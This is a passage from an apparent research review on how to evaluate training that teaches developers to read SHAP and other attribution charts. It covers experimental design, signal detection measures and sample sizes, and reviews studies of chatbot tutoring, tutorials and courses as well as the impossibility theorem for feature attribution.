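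The choice of control activity affects how the results can be interpreted. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) discusses experiments on Bad News, an online game meant to help players spot misinformation. In several of these, the control group played Tetris. Tetris players see no misinformation, so a difference between the groups could come from seeing the material and not from the lesson. The paper favours a control group that sees the same material without the training. At the bank, the control group could spend the 90 minutes summarising the same SHAP charts, with no instruction or feedback.

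Random assignment stops the keenest developers from choosing the training. It also controls for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme next time. If 100 developers each have a 50% chance of getting any out-of-scope question right, about 14 of them will get no more than two of the eight right through bad luck alone, averaging about 22%. If a manager trains only those 14, they will average about 50% on the next test even if the training is useless. If a randomly chosen half of the 14 were trained instead, the untrained half would improve about as much.

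A team that can't randomise might instead compare people with similar first-test scores, but this is a weaker method. *Conditioning on the pre-test versus gain score modeling* (2021) explains that when the first test is imperfect, matching on its scores removes only part of the existing difference in ability, and the rest distorts the estimated effect of the training.

### Test forms and later tests

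People could remember their answers if the questions never changed, so the department writes two equivalent forms, A and B. Each question in A has a counterpart in B that tests the same misconception with a different applicant. Half of each group takes A first, and the other half takes B first. If B is 10 points easier, it adds 10 points to one half's apparent gain and subtracts 10 from the other's, so the errors cancel. The third test needs a third form so that people don't repeat the one they took six weeks earlier.

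Seabrooke and colleagues checked a result that may have lacked this protection. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India found that they told true headlines from fake ones better after playing Bad News, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it. Seabrooke and colleagues varied the order of the sets among 150 people of Indian nationality and found no improvement. Even participants who saw the sets in the original order didn't improve, so the order may not explain the earlier result. The researchers also point out that each test had only eight headlines, few enough for results to vary a lot between studies.

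A test straight after the session can't show what people will remember. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 articles that had adequately tested people two weeks or more after training against common errors of judgement. The second test may also help people remember the training. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites an experiment in which the benefits of a misinformation game wore off after two months, but lasted for three if people took tests in between. A six-week result from the bank would therefore apply to training plus a test, which is a reason to keep the test in the course.

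Some people also drop out before a delayed test. In Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), *Debiasing Decisions*, 278 people joined the first experiment, 243 completed the laboratory session and 196 completed a follow-up eight weeks later. Suppose ten of the bank's trained developers score 40% and ten score 80%, for an average of 60%. If five of the low scorers skip the third test, the average of the rest is 67%, although nobody has learned anything. A control group doesn't fix this if different kinds of people leave each group. The department should report how many people left each group and how they had scored on the first test.

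It can also estimate the missing scores. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) used multiple imputation on data from 4,551 students, 42% of whom lacked one of their two test scores. This method fills each gap many times with plausible values based on the other data, then combines the results. It usually works better than dropping everyone with a missing score, but it can't correct for people leaving for reasons the data don't reflect.

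### Transfer to new charts

People can learn to pass a test without learning the subject. For example, a trainer might tell developers to answer "cannot tell" to every question that starts with "what if". That answer is always correct for SHAP bars, so the rule would raise scores on both forms of the test.

A new plot type tests whether people have only memorised a rule about which questions are out of scope. Readers can't answer "What if the balance were $5,000?" from a SHAP chart, but they can from an ICE plot, which traces the applicant's score as the balance varies. They can get this question right by checking what the plot contains, but not by applying a memorised rule that what-if questions are unanswerable. Similarly, a new dataset, such as hospital records, tests whether people have only learned facts about the bank's model. The people who write the training shouldn't see any of the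 test questions.

Morewedge and colleagues built a similar check into their experiment, which compared a training game with a training video. The game taught three forms of confirmation bias and the test covered six, so they could score the untaught forms separately. They also tested whether people could recognise the biases by name. Straight after training, the video group did better at that, but the game group made fewer biased judgements. A team that asked only for definitions would have picked the video. (The game also took about an hour and the video half an hour, and no group went untrained, so the design can't separate the format from the extra time or rule out practice.)

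Korteling and colleagues set a stricter standard for transfer, requiring behaviour to improve in a realistic task that people don't know is a test. Bownds (2019), in *training to reduce cognitive biases*, quotes the summary of an experiment that tried this with 290 graduate students. All of them received the training, but their timetables determined whether it came before or after an unannounced business case modelled on the Challenger space shuttle launch. Students trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution. The bank could ask developers to review a colleague's draft that says "more savings would raise this applicant's score", and count how many object. The developers should have agreed beforehand to unannounced exercises.

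### The difference in gains

The results on the eight out-of-scope questions might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Group | First test | Second test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Control | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

The estimated effect of the training is the difference in gains, 30 − 10 = 20 points. Without a control group, the department would have estimated the effect at 30 points.

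### The caution trap

The 20 points may still not mean that the trained developers understand SHAP charts better. Anyone who chooses "cannot tell" more often will score higher on out-of-scope questions, so the department also has to check scores on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" is wrong.

Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. It assumes that each question gives a person some degree of doubt about whether the chart contains the answer, and that the person chooses "cannot tell" when the doubt passes a personal threshold. Out-of-scope questions should cause more doubt on average. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average doubt for the two types of question, in standard deviations:

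d′ = z(correct "cannot tell" rate) − z(wrong "cannot tell" rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.25 for 60% and about −0.52 for 30%. A d′ of 0 means a person can't tell the two types of question apart.

Suppose the trained developers gave these answers:

| Test | "Cannot tell" when correct | "Cannot tell" when wrong | Simple difference | d′ |
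|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 − (−0.52) = 0.78 |

Their d′ has barely changed. They lowered their threshold for saying "cannot tell" and now say it more often about all questions, including three in ten of those that the chart does answer. If the rate of wrong "cannot tell" answers had stayed at 0.10, d′ would have doubled to about 1.53.

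The earlier correction, subtracting one rate from the other, has this problem too, because the difference rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and looks like progress. Comparing the results with the control group's can't reveal the problem either. If the control group's wrong rate rose from 0.10 to 0.15 as its correct rate rose from 0.30 to 0.40, its d′ would also end at 0.78. The trained group's correct rate would then have risen 20 points more than the control group's, even though the two groups ended with the same discrimination.

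More caution may still be worthwhile, because a developer who needlessly answers "cannot tell" wastes a few minutes running the model, while one who over-reads a chart may give a customer bad advice. But a poster with the words "if in doubt, run the model" could produce the same caution for much less money than training.

Misinformation researchers have argued about this for several years. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, a 2023 re-analysis of experiments on the game Bad News found that it mostly made people more suspicious of all news, true or false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that such a shift alone can look like a benefit with some mixtures of test items. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found instead that games and videos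 improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. So a team can't assume either outcome, and has to include enough answerable questions to find out which one its training produces.

There is some evidence about this for explanations of models. In Xuan and colleagues' 2026 online experiment, people who had used a chatbot that explained a chart's limits did better on both the out-of-scope questions and the answerable ones. Added caution alone would have made them do worse on the answerable questions.

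With only eight questions of each type, many people will have a rate of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to the count and one to the number of questions, so that 0 of 8 becomes 0.5 of 9. Another option is to have people rate from 1 to 7 how sure they are that the chart contains the answer, as Seabrooke and colleagues did with ratings of headlines. For the bank, the measure would then be the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one, counting ties as half. Someone who guesses would be expected to score 0.5.

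### Allowing for people and questions

Averages treat 16 answers from one developer as if they came from 16 developers. They also ignore the fact that some questions are harder than others. A mixed-effects logistic model handles both by predicting each answer separately:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × trained + b₂ × after + b₃ × trained × after + person + question

"Trained" is 1 for the training group and 0 for the control group, and "after" is 1 for the second test and 0 for the first. The person term raises or lowers the odds for all of one developer's answers, and the question term does the same for all answers to one question. The model treats the person terms as random draws from a population of developers, and the question terms as random draws from a population of possible questions.

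The coefficient b₃ is the difference in gains, in log-odds. If we leave out the person and question terms, we can calculate it from the invented figures. The odds of a correct answer are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 at 30%, 0.67 at 40% and 1.5 at 60%. Training multiplied the odds by 3.5, and the control activity multiplied them by 1.56. The ratio of these two factors is 2.25, and b₃ is its natural logarithm, 0.81.

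Xuan and colleagues used a model of this kind, with terms for each person and question. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used one in their study of fraud analysts to separate the effect of an explanation from the effects of case difficulty, analyst experience and repeated exposure.

The department can use the same approach to test for the caution trap. It makes "chose 'cannot tell'" the outcome, adds a term for whether the question was out of scope, and lets that term interact with "trained" and "after". If the department also replaces the log-odds with z, the three-way interaction is the difference between the two groups' gains in d′. In the invented example, that difference is close to zero.

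### How many developers

For a comparison of two groups' gains, a standard approximation is

people per group = 16 × s² / D²

Here D is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of individual gains. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of D.

With eight questions on each test, luck alone gives individual gains a standard deviation of up to about 25 points. Suppose people also differ in how much they learn, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Then s is about 29, and detecting a difference of 20 points takes 34 people per group. With 16 out-of-scope questions on each test, s falls to about 23 and the study needs 22 people per group. Lengthening the tests is usually easier than recruiting more developers, although tired people answer carelessly.

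If three in ten people leave before the last test, as in the study by Morewedge and colleagues, the department has to recruit about 32 per group to end up with 22. A large company, or a few smaller ones together, could recruit that many. With ten per group, a typical size for studies of data scientists, the study would reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more.

Published sample sizes aren't a safe guide because they depend on the size of the effect the researchers hoped to find. Seabrooke and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people for a 95% chance of detecting a fairly small change within one group. Xuan and colleagues aimed for 53 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, and didn't give a first test. Skipping the first test is legitimate with random assignment, but including one helps a small study by accounting for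 some of the variation between people.

Recruiting students instead would make it easier to get enough participants, but the study would then measure the effect of training on students. A small study of developers that reports its range of uncertainty is more useful to the bank, and other companies can add their own results if they use the same test.

### A machine-learning test for school pupils

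Physics teachers have shared tests in this way since 1992, when the Force Concept Inventory appeared. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of the main ideas in a subject, with wrong answers that match common misconceptions.

*Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding* (Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner, 2026) uses a machine learning test that covers seven concepts, such as the importance of data quality and the difference between training a model and using it. Each concept appears in one question about unlocking a phone by face recognition and one about ChatGPT. Pupils mostly mark statements as true or false. The false statements come from misconceptions found in earlier research, such as the belief that a model stores its training data and looks things up in it.

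Eighty-three German ninth-graders took the inventory before and after a three-hour workshop in which they trained an image classifier. Their average score rose from 26.4 to 31.0 out of 51. Guessing would give a score of about 25, so the pupils started with little usable knowledge.

To judge the size of this improvement, the researchers used normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

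g = (after − before) / (maximum − before) = (31.04 − 26.41) / (51 − 26.41) = 0.188

A gain below 0.3 is low and one above 0.7 is high by the usual convention, which comes from Richard Hake's 1998 survey of physics courses.

The weakness of g is that it depends on where people start. The bank's trained group went from 30% to 60%, so its g is 30/70 = 0.43. A team that went from 80% to 90% would have a g of 0.50, although it gained only a third as many points. In Nissen and colleagues' data from 89 courses, g had a correlation of 0.43 with the average first-test score. Men gained more than women in 33 of 43 courses when measured by g, and men had nearly always started higher. They gained more in only 22 when measured by Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores. For Marx and colleagues' pupils, d is about 0.73, which many researchers would call a medium to large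 effect, so the workshop looks fairly good by d but weak by g.

Normalised gain works even worse for individuals. A developer who drops from 95% to 75% has a g of −4, and *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) notes that g is undefined for someone with a perfect score on the first test. A class average also doesn't show who learned. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) points out that measurement error alone can make gains seem to depend on the first score. The difference between the two groups' gains, reported in percentage points alongside their starting scores, is easier to interpret than normalised gain.

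The inventory's results on individual questions are more informative than its total score. Pupils improved on model evaluation and on the difference between training and use, but not significantly on how models work internally. They also became less likely to accept the correct statement that a text generator uses rules it has learned itself. Marx and colleagues suspect that the workshop emphasized developers' choices so much that pupils underestimated the model's own role. Transfer was unexpectedly uneven, with most of the improvement in the ChatGPT questions although the pupils had worked with images.

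The study had no control group, used the same questions before and after the workshop, and had no follow-up test after the one given straight after the workshop. Using a validated test doesn't make up for those gaps. Some of the 4.6-point gain may come from practice with the questions, and nobody knows how much of the rest lasted.

### What an inventory for attribution scores would need

Researchers have mostly written new questions for each study of SHAP values or saliency maps, which makes the results hard to compare. A shared inventory would have to start with a list of concepts that experts agree on. That list would surely include the baseline, the units, the difference between local and global explanations, and the difference between a contribution and the effect of a change. *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026) gives an idea of how much work this first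 stage takes, since it covers only that stage for an inventory on visualisation design.

According to *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025), test writers who skip that stage end up testing the topics in their own course, so the first test is a poor measure of what people knew. Agreement may be hard to reach for attribution scores, because one study marked a reading of a plot as correct and another marked the same reading as over-reading.

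The wrong answers in the inventory should be mistakes that developers make. Studies of data scientists have already found several, such as the belief that a SHAP value is a slope. About half the questions should have "cannot tell from this explanation" as the right answer. The inventory would also need several kinds of plot and at least two versions that pilot tests with developers had shown to be equally difficult.

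Some developers will never have seen a SHAP chart. Some inventories in advanced physics come with a recommendation to use them only after a course, because beginners can do little but guess and find the test demoralising. A short introduction to the chart before the first test would avoid this, as long as both groups get it.

Companies should not use such a test to hire or promote people. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) warns that high stakes tempt people to memorise answers and teachers to teach to the test. Once employees share the questions and answers, a high score no longer shows that the person who took it understands the charts.

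## What training and corrective feedback have achieved

A limited literature search found no study that trained developers or clinicians to read attribution scores and tested them before and after. The closest experiments tested university students and staff, or members of the public. Participants did better after less than 20 minutes of asking questions about an explanation, but none of the experiments checked whether the improvement lasted.

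### Asking an expert

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, gave 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore the same test before and after a short session. Participants saw five photographs that three image classifiers had labelled identically, and had to pick the most accurate classifier by comparing explanations. The classifiers' accuracy on a standard image collection ranged from 56.5% to 84.1%. Some participants saw Grad-CAM maps, and others saw LIME explanations, which outline the parts of the photograph that most influenced the label.

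Between the tests, half the participants spent an average of 15 minutes typing questions to what they thought was a chatbot, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations by themselves.

| Explanation | Session | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Expert | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Expert | 82% | 92% |
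| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |

With either kind of explanation, people who talked to the expert gained 12 percentage points more than people who only read, or a little over half a question on a five-question test. Reading alone made almost no difference.

People could do well on this test without understanding the maps. Zhang and colleagues chose photographs for which the better classifiers had more sensible-looking explanations, such as a map that covered a cat's head and body but not the background, so participants could succeed by picking the map they would have drawn themselves. That is a bad habit for a developer, because a map can look sensible even when the classifier often fails.

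The Grad-CAM results suggest that many participants did this. They chose correctly more than 80% of the time before the session, although they rated their understanding at only about 4 out of 7. Several thought the heatmap showed temperature. One asked how anyone could work out the heat from a picture, since "the animal isn't generating heat". Others thought the classifier used LIME to make its predictions.

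The experts had not anticipated many of these confusions. Only 16 of the 397 questions were about reading the picture, such as what the colours meant. Most of the rest were about what machine learning and explanation methods are, how they work, and where they fail. Developers know what a classifier is, but they may also need some teaching about explanation methods, since many respondents to the 2020 survey of data scientists thought SHAP values were the model's predictions.

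### Replacing the expert with a chatbot

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with real chatbots and 60 people who were not AI experts. One group used LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can discuss images. Another used a version that the researchers had trained further on artificial conversations about explanations, after filtering out answers that seemed false. The third group read for 15 minutes. Participants again had to choose the best of three classifiers, so guessing would score 33%.

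| Explanation | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | Specially trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% → 32% | 36% → 44% | 36% → 52% |
| Grad-CAM | 80% → 84% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 20% → 24% | 24% → 28% | 20% → 44% |
| SHAP | 44% → 48% | 48% → 60% | 48% → 80% |

On average, people gained 2 percentage points from reading, 8 from LLaVA-1.5 and 21 from the specially trained chatbot. Each cell of the table describes only five people, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single cell. In the SHAP cell, where scores rose from 48% to 80%, the five people together gave 12 correct answers out of 25 before the session and 20 afterwards. The test has the same weakness as in 2023.

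Developers can also learn mistakes from a chatbot. Three people checked 30 answers from each chatbot and rated about 83% of the specially trained one's answers as factually correct, compared with 72% for LLaVA-1.5. During training, the filter caught an answer that claimed Grad-CAM has no limitations. Newer language models are much more capable than LLaVA-1.5, so we can't infer from these error rates how often a current chatbot would be wrong. A company that trains developers with a chatbot should still check its answers about what a chart can't show, because developers are least able to check those themselves.

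### Why naming a mistake may help

Xuan and colleagues designed their chatbot to correct misreadings directly, because people in their earlier interviews had often kept a misreading even after receiving the right information. They drew on research into knowledge revision, or how people update their beliefs. According to a framework by the psychologists Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien, learning something new doesn't erase an old belief, and people revise the belief more successfully if they have both it and a plausible alternative in mind at once.

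A refutation text applies this idea in three steps. It states the misconception, explains why it is wrong and supplies a correct alternative. For the applicant with a balance of $1,200, it might read:

"The −8 beside the balance compares the current balance with the baseline, so it doesn't mean that more savings would raise the score. This curve shows what the model would output at other balances."

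Xuan and colleagues cite evidence that such texts can change misconceptions more effectively than correct information alone. They also cite a 2017 study by Rich and others, in which people revised misconceptions more successfully when they received an explanation in addition to being told they were wrong. If this also holds for charts, telling developers only that "SHAP values are not slopes" will help less than also telling them what the values are and where to find the slope.

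### A chatbot that explains a chart's limits

The team's online experiment had 316 participants, mostly without technical training. They worked with the credit-limit model from the interviews, and each person saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves, which trace the score as one feature varies. Xuan and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of support:

- **Chart only.** People studied the charts of two sample applicants, with a short note on what the chart shows.
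- **Limits.** People also asked a chatbot at least five questions about each sample applicant. When the chart couldn't answer a question, the chatbot said so and explained why.
- **Limits and answer.** The chatbot did the same, then supplied another explanation that did answer the question. Someone who asked what a SHAP chart implied about raising a feature would also get an ICE curve.

Everyone then took a ten-question test about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The chart contained the answers to four of the questions but not to the other six.

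| Support | SHAP, answerable | SHAP, out of scope | ICE, out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits and answer | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

On the out-of-scope questions about SHAP, people with only the chart scored about as well as chance, despite the note. Learning about the chart's limits raised scores by 21 percentage points, and supplying the missing explanation added another 16. For ICE curves, these gains were about 18 and 26 points. The fuller support also raised scores on answerable ICE questions by 13.4 points over the chart alone. Scores on the answerable questions did not differ significantly between the two chatbots for either type of chart.

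These separate scores are more useful than the paper's overall scores, not all of which match them. With four answerable and six out-of-scope questions, the chart-only group's overall SHAP score should be about 44%, but the paper gives 49.3%.

Scores rose on both types of question, so the improvement was not just extra caution. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers to the answerable questions were "cannot tell", so we can't calculate d′, the measure of discrimination. But we can find a minimum for the group with the fullest support. Even if all its wrong answers to answerable SHAP questions were "cannot tell", its d′ would be 1.26:

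d′ = z(0.657) − z(0.196) = 0.40 − (−0.86) = 1.26

The chart-only group could match this only if it wrongly chose "cannot tell" on at most about 3% of answerable questions. That is possible but seems unlikely, since the group got 32% of those questions wrong. The chatbot therefore probably helped people see which questions the chart could answer. But even with the fullest support, people gave unsupported answers to about a third of the out-of-scope questions about SHAP and two fifths of those about ICE.

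People did not rate either type of chart as significantly easier to understand after using a chatbot, although their scores had risen. For SHAP, those who learned only about the limits rated the chart as less detailed than the chart-only group did, possibly because they had just heard what was missing from it.

### Time, practice and missing comparisons

The chart-only group finished the whole study in 10.1 minutes on average, compared with 15.7 and 16.2 minutes for the chatbot groups. Some of the chatbot groups' gain over the chart alone may therefore come from spending longer with the material. Extra time is a less likely reason for the gap between the two chatbot groups, because people spent 6.4 minutes talking to one chatbot and 7.4 to the other.

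The chatbot groups also got practice that closely resembled the test. They were instructed to find out what the chart could and could not show, and were given suggested questions, such as whether a better on-time payment rate would raise the applicant's score. The test asked how the score would change if one of the applicant's features increased. Participants could have memorised that a SHAP chart doesn't answer this kind of question, without understanding why. Everyone took the test on the type of chart they had studied, so it's impossible to tell from the results how many people did that.

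A fairer comparison would give the chart-only group the same time and practice questions, without the corrections. Another useful group would receive the missing explanation but no statement of the chart's limits. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because the interviews had suggested that such support didn't work reliably. The experiment therefore shows that supplying an answer adds something to explaining the limits. It doesn't show that explaining the limits is necessary, and the only evidence for that comes from the nine interviews.

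Without a test before the session, we can't tell how much any individual learned. There was no later test either, so the gains might have faded within days.

The experiment also did not include a group of experts. Of the 316 participants, 71% reported less than moderate familiarity with AI, and only 11 claimed extensive knowledge. Developers might learn faster because they already know what features and predictions are, but those who have treated SHAP values as slopes for years might be harder to correct. Xuan and colleagues recommend testing the chatbot on expert users.

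A team that built such a chatbot would need to check that it picks the right explanation. The researchers' chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, chose an appropriate tool for 83 of 100 sampled questions.

### What tutorials have taught

Many studies of explanations begin with a tutorial, but few measure what people learn from it. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), people who spent longer on a tutorial for an interpretability tool tended to answer later questions more accurately, including some with less experience of machine learning. The tutorial may have helped them, or careful people may have spent longer on both the tutorial and the questions. *CoAX* excluded 165 people who failed a simple comprehension check after its tutorial. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how people use an explanation they understand, but the results don't apply to people the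 tutorial failed to teach.

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) compared tutorials with no tutorial. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which paid writers had made up without visiting the hotels. A simple model did this with 86.3% accuracy, and the researchers wanted to know whether people could learn the patterns it used.

Some of the 480 crowd workers read a list of guidelines. One guideline was that genuine reviews tend to describe the room and location more specifically. Others worked through ten example reviews. They guessed whether each was genuine, then saw the right answer, the model's prediction and its ten most important words, coloured green for genuine and red for fake. Another group got both guidelines and examples, and a control group got neither. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help from the model.

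Workers were about 60% accurate after the tutorials, compared with 50% for guessing. Those given any kind of tutorial were more accurate than those given none, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and for randomly chosen examples. Group assignment explained about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Of the workers who got both guidelines and examples, 90% called the tutorial useful, but this group was no more accurate than the other trained groups.

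This experiment scored workers on whether they could tell if a review was fake, not on whether they knew what the model had predicted or what a coloured word meant. It therefore did not test whether they understood an explanation. A worker could do well by following the guidelines without ever seeing an attribution score, and one who understood every coloured word in the tutorial could still fail to spot new fakes.

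In a second experiment with another 480 workers, everyone got the combined tutorial, and some also saw coloured words in the reviews they had to judge. Accuracy rose from about 60% to about 70% when the colours showed which words pointed to a fake review. Highlights that showed only how important each word was, not whether it pointed to a fake, made no significant difference. The rise in accuracy need not mean that workers understood the model, because they could have just counted the red and green words.

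A smaller study by Lai and colleagues gives some idea of how people interpreted the colours. Sixteen engineering graduate students, most of them in computer science, thought aloud as they worked. All 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why certain words were highlighted and made up their own reasons. Seven of them relied on memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive."

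A plausible reason why "Chicago" suggests a fake review is that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. Readers couldn't work this out from the colour alone. Students learned from the examples which words the model associated with fakes, but had to guess why. Several asked for an explanation, which a refutation text would provide.

### Short briefings for clinicians

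Hospital studies have trained people to use SHAP, but have mostly reported whether the trainees used it or liked it. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, nurses received one hour of training on a scheduling system with SHAP explanations. Afterwards, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the explanations, and those who used them more tended to be more satisfied. The researchers point out that they measured how often nurses looked at the explanations, not whether the nurses interpreted the rankings correctly.

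*Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes interviews with cardiovascular health professionals, several of whom were unsure at first what the axis labels and units on a SHAP chart meant. The researchers report that a brief explanation cleared this up and that most interviewees then found the chart intuitive. One clinician was pleased that the most important feature, a blood marker used to detect heart failure, was the one they would have guessed. But someone can recognise a familiar feature at the top of a chart without knowing what its score means. An out-of-scope question, such as what the model would predict if the marker fell, would better test what the explanation had taught.

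### A university course

The most extensive training in this literature is a one-semester master's course at the University of Edinburgh, described in *Explainability in machine learning* (2025). Its nine lectures and four practical tutorials cover SHAP, ICE curves, counterfactuals and several other methods. A preprint, *Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), had already described the course. The 2025 paper's stated aim is to address the misuse of explanation tools that researchers had found among data scientists.

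Some of the course's exercises cover the right questions. Students discuss what a SHAP value of −1.5 means, whether SHAP values can be expressed as probabilities, and how someone could hide a model's bias from SHAP. The paper doesn't report how many students could answer these questions before or after the course.

It reports a survey instead, in which 16 students rated how well the course had met its four learning objectives. The average ratings were about 4 out of 5. It also gives a course-quality score of 12,050, which appears to be the total over 16 people and 12 survey items, or about 63 per answer on a scale from −100 to 100. The students liked the course, and seven in eight were new to the subject. But the survey measured their opinion of the teaching and of their own abilities, not their comprehension.

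The final project comes closer to a test. Students trained a model, applied at least two explanation methods and argued for keeping or rejecting the model. Everyone passed, but 15% passed only narrowly because they made too little use of what the explanations showed. The markers looked for working code, a reasonable procedure and substantial arguments, and a student could meet those standards while still reading too much into a chart. Nobody did the project before the course, so there is no baseline.

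The paper also cites the students' choice of methods as evidence of learning. About 89% used three or more, which it describes as a sign of confidence. Most of these students compared SHAP scores with LIME scores, and the paper presents this as a check that a feature's importance was robust. But the two scores can differ even when both are correct, so whether the comparison showed understanding depends on what the students concluded from it.

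Some of the teaching material could encourage misreadings. The paper describes SHAP as building a linear model around a case and reading its coefficients as importance scores. This is a fair description of KernelSHAP, but the linear model's inputs record only whether each feature is present. Students who don't know this could easily conclude that SHAP values are slopes. The paper also recommends showing students how to translate results for other people, giving the example "credit history accounts for 40% of loan decisions". SHAP values don't support that sentence unless the speaker says what the 40% is a percentage of. A team that writes its own training should have someone check the sample answers for overinterpretation before developers learn from them.

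Students found it hardest to analyse and evaluate the explanations. The paper therefore recommends more practice in interpretation, including exercises where students look for problems in deliberately flawed explanations. It mentions that data scientists in banking have taken the course, but it analyses only the university students' responses.

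## The limits of simple explanations

Instead of training its developers, a company could prevent some mistakes by designing explanations that are harder to misread. People misread force plots more often than bar charts, and experienced users have misread plots with different scales, so a better layout should prevent many reading errors. Over-reading is harder to prevent through design because the explanation lacks the information the reader wants. A clear note can stop someone from guessing how a higher balance would change a score, but they still can't get the answer from the SHAP value.

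### Easy to read and easy to over-read

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan and colleagues tested 200 UK residents on four simple explanations. Of these participants, 79% reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. They saw predictions of disease risk from a logistic regression or a decision tree. For each explanation, they judged one answerable and one out-of-scope statement as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The last two columns give the share of correct answers.

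| Explanation | What it showed | Answerable statement | Out-of-scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How one patient's prediction changes as two features vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each feature overall | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would reverse one patient's prediction | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | The formula or tree itself | 50% | about 27% |

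(The approximate figures come from the study's regression coefficients.) Guessing would give 33%, so with three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance on out-of-scope statements.

The two explanations that people read best had the lowest out-of-scope scores, and participants also rated them easiest to understand. The data only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that the more comprehensible an explanation is, the more it misleads. People recognised the limits of the counterfactual significantly more often than those of the other three, but feature importance and the decision surface did not differ reliably from the model architecture. Each person also judged only one out-of-scope statement per explanation, and some statements may have been harder than others. The evidence is stronger that, for all four explanations, people were better at reading the information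 shown than at noticing what was missing.

People who read too much into feature importance or the model architecture were more confident than those who saw the limits. For the other two explanations, the difference was not significant. People who scored high on the answerable statements did no better on the out-of-scope ones. Participants with a background in science or technology read the explanations better, but were not reliably better at recognizing their limits. Only 61 participants had such a background and few of them knew much about machine learning, so this is weak evidence about developers.

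A better chart could have prevented some of this over-reading. One out-of-scope statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The logistic regression chart would have shown whether this was true if the researchers had not removed the signs of the coefficients. SHAP charts do show signs, but some readers then treat the sign as advice about which way to change a feature.

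### Why SHAP values can't settle what a change would do

Models A and B had the same SHAP value at the middle level but responded in opposite ways to a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any sufficiently flexible class of models contains such pairs, whichever applicant, feature and type of response a developer asks about.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP values and integrated gradients have both properties.

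The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range in question. If the developer asks about balances between $1,000 and $1,400, one past applicant in the baseline with $1,500 can be enough. The class of models must be able to combine any behaviour inside that range with a wide choice of behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

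A model with one feature shows how the proof works (the figures are invented). Suppose half of the bank's past applicants have balances near $1,200 and an average score of 52, while the rest average 68. The overall average is 60, so an applicant with a $1,200 balance and a score of 52 has a SHAP value of −8.

Now suppose the score rises with the balance near $1,200, and someone changes the model so that the score falls there instead. The applicant still gets 52, but the average for the nearby group becomes 54. If the model also gives the distant group an average of 66, the overall average is still 60 and the SHAP value is still −8, so the same bar now goes with advice to lower the balance instead of raising it.

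The SHAP value can also change when the model's behaviour near the applicant doesn't. If the original model gave the distant group an average of 36 instead of 68, the overall average would be 44 and the applicant's SHAP value would be +8. The model's output for anyone with a balance near $1,200 would stay the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's task as a test between two possibilities, such as "a higher balance raises the score" and "a higher balance lowers it". Specificity is the reader's chance of being right in the worst case where the first is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any rule that relies only on the attribution scores,

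specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, so it already reaches the limit. The result is the same if the developer asks whether the output responds to the feature at all.

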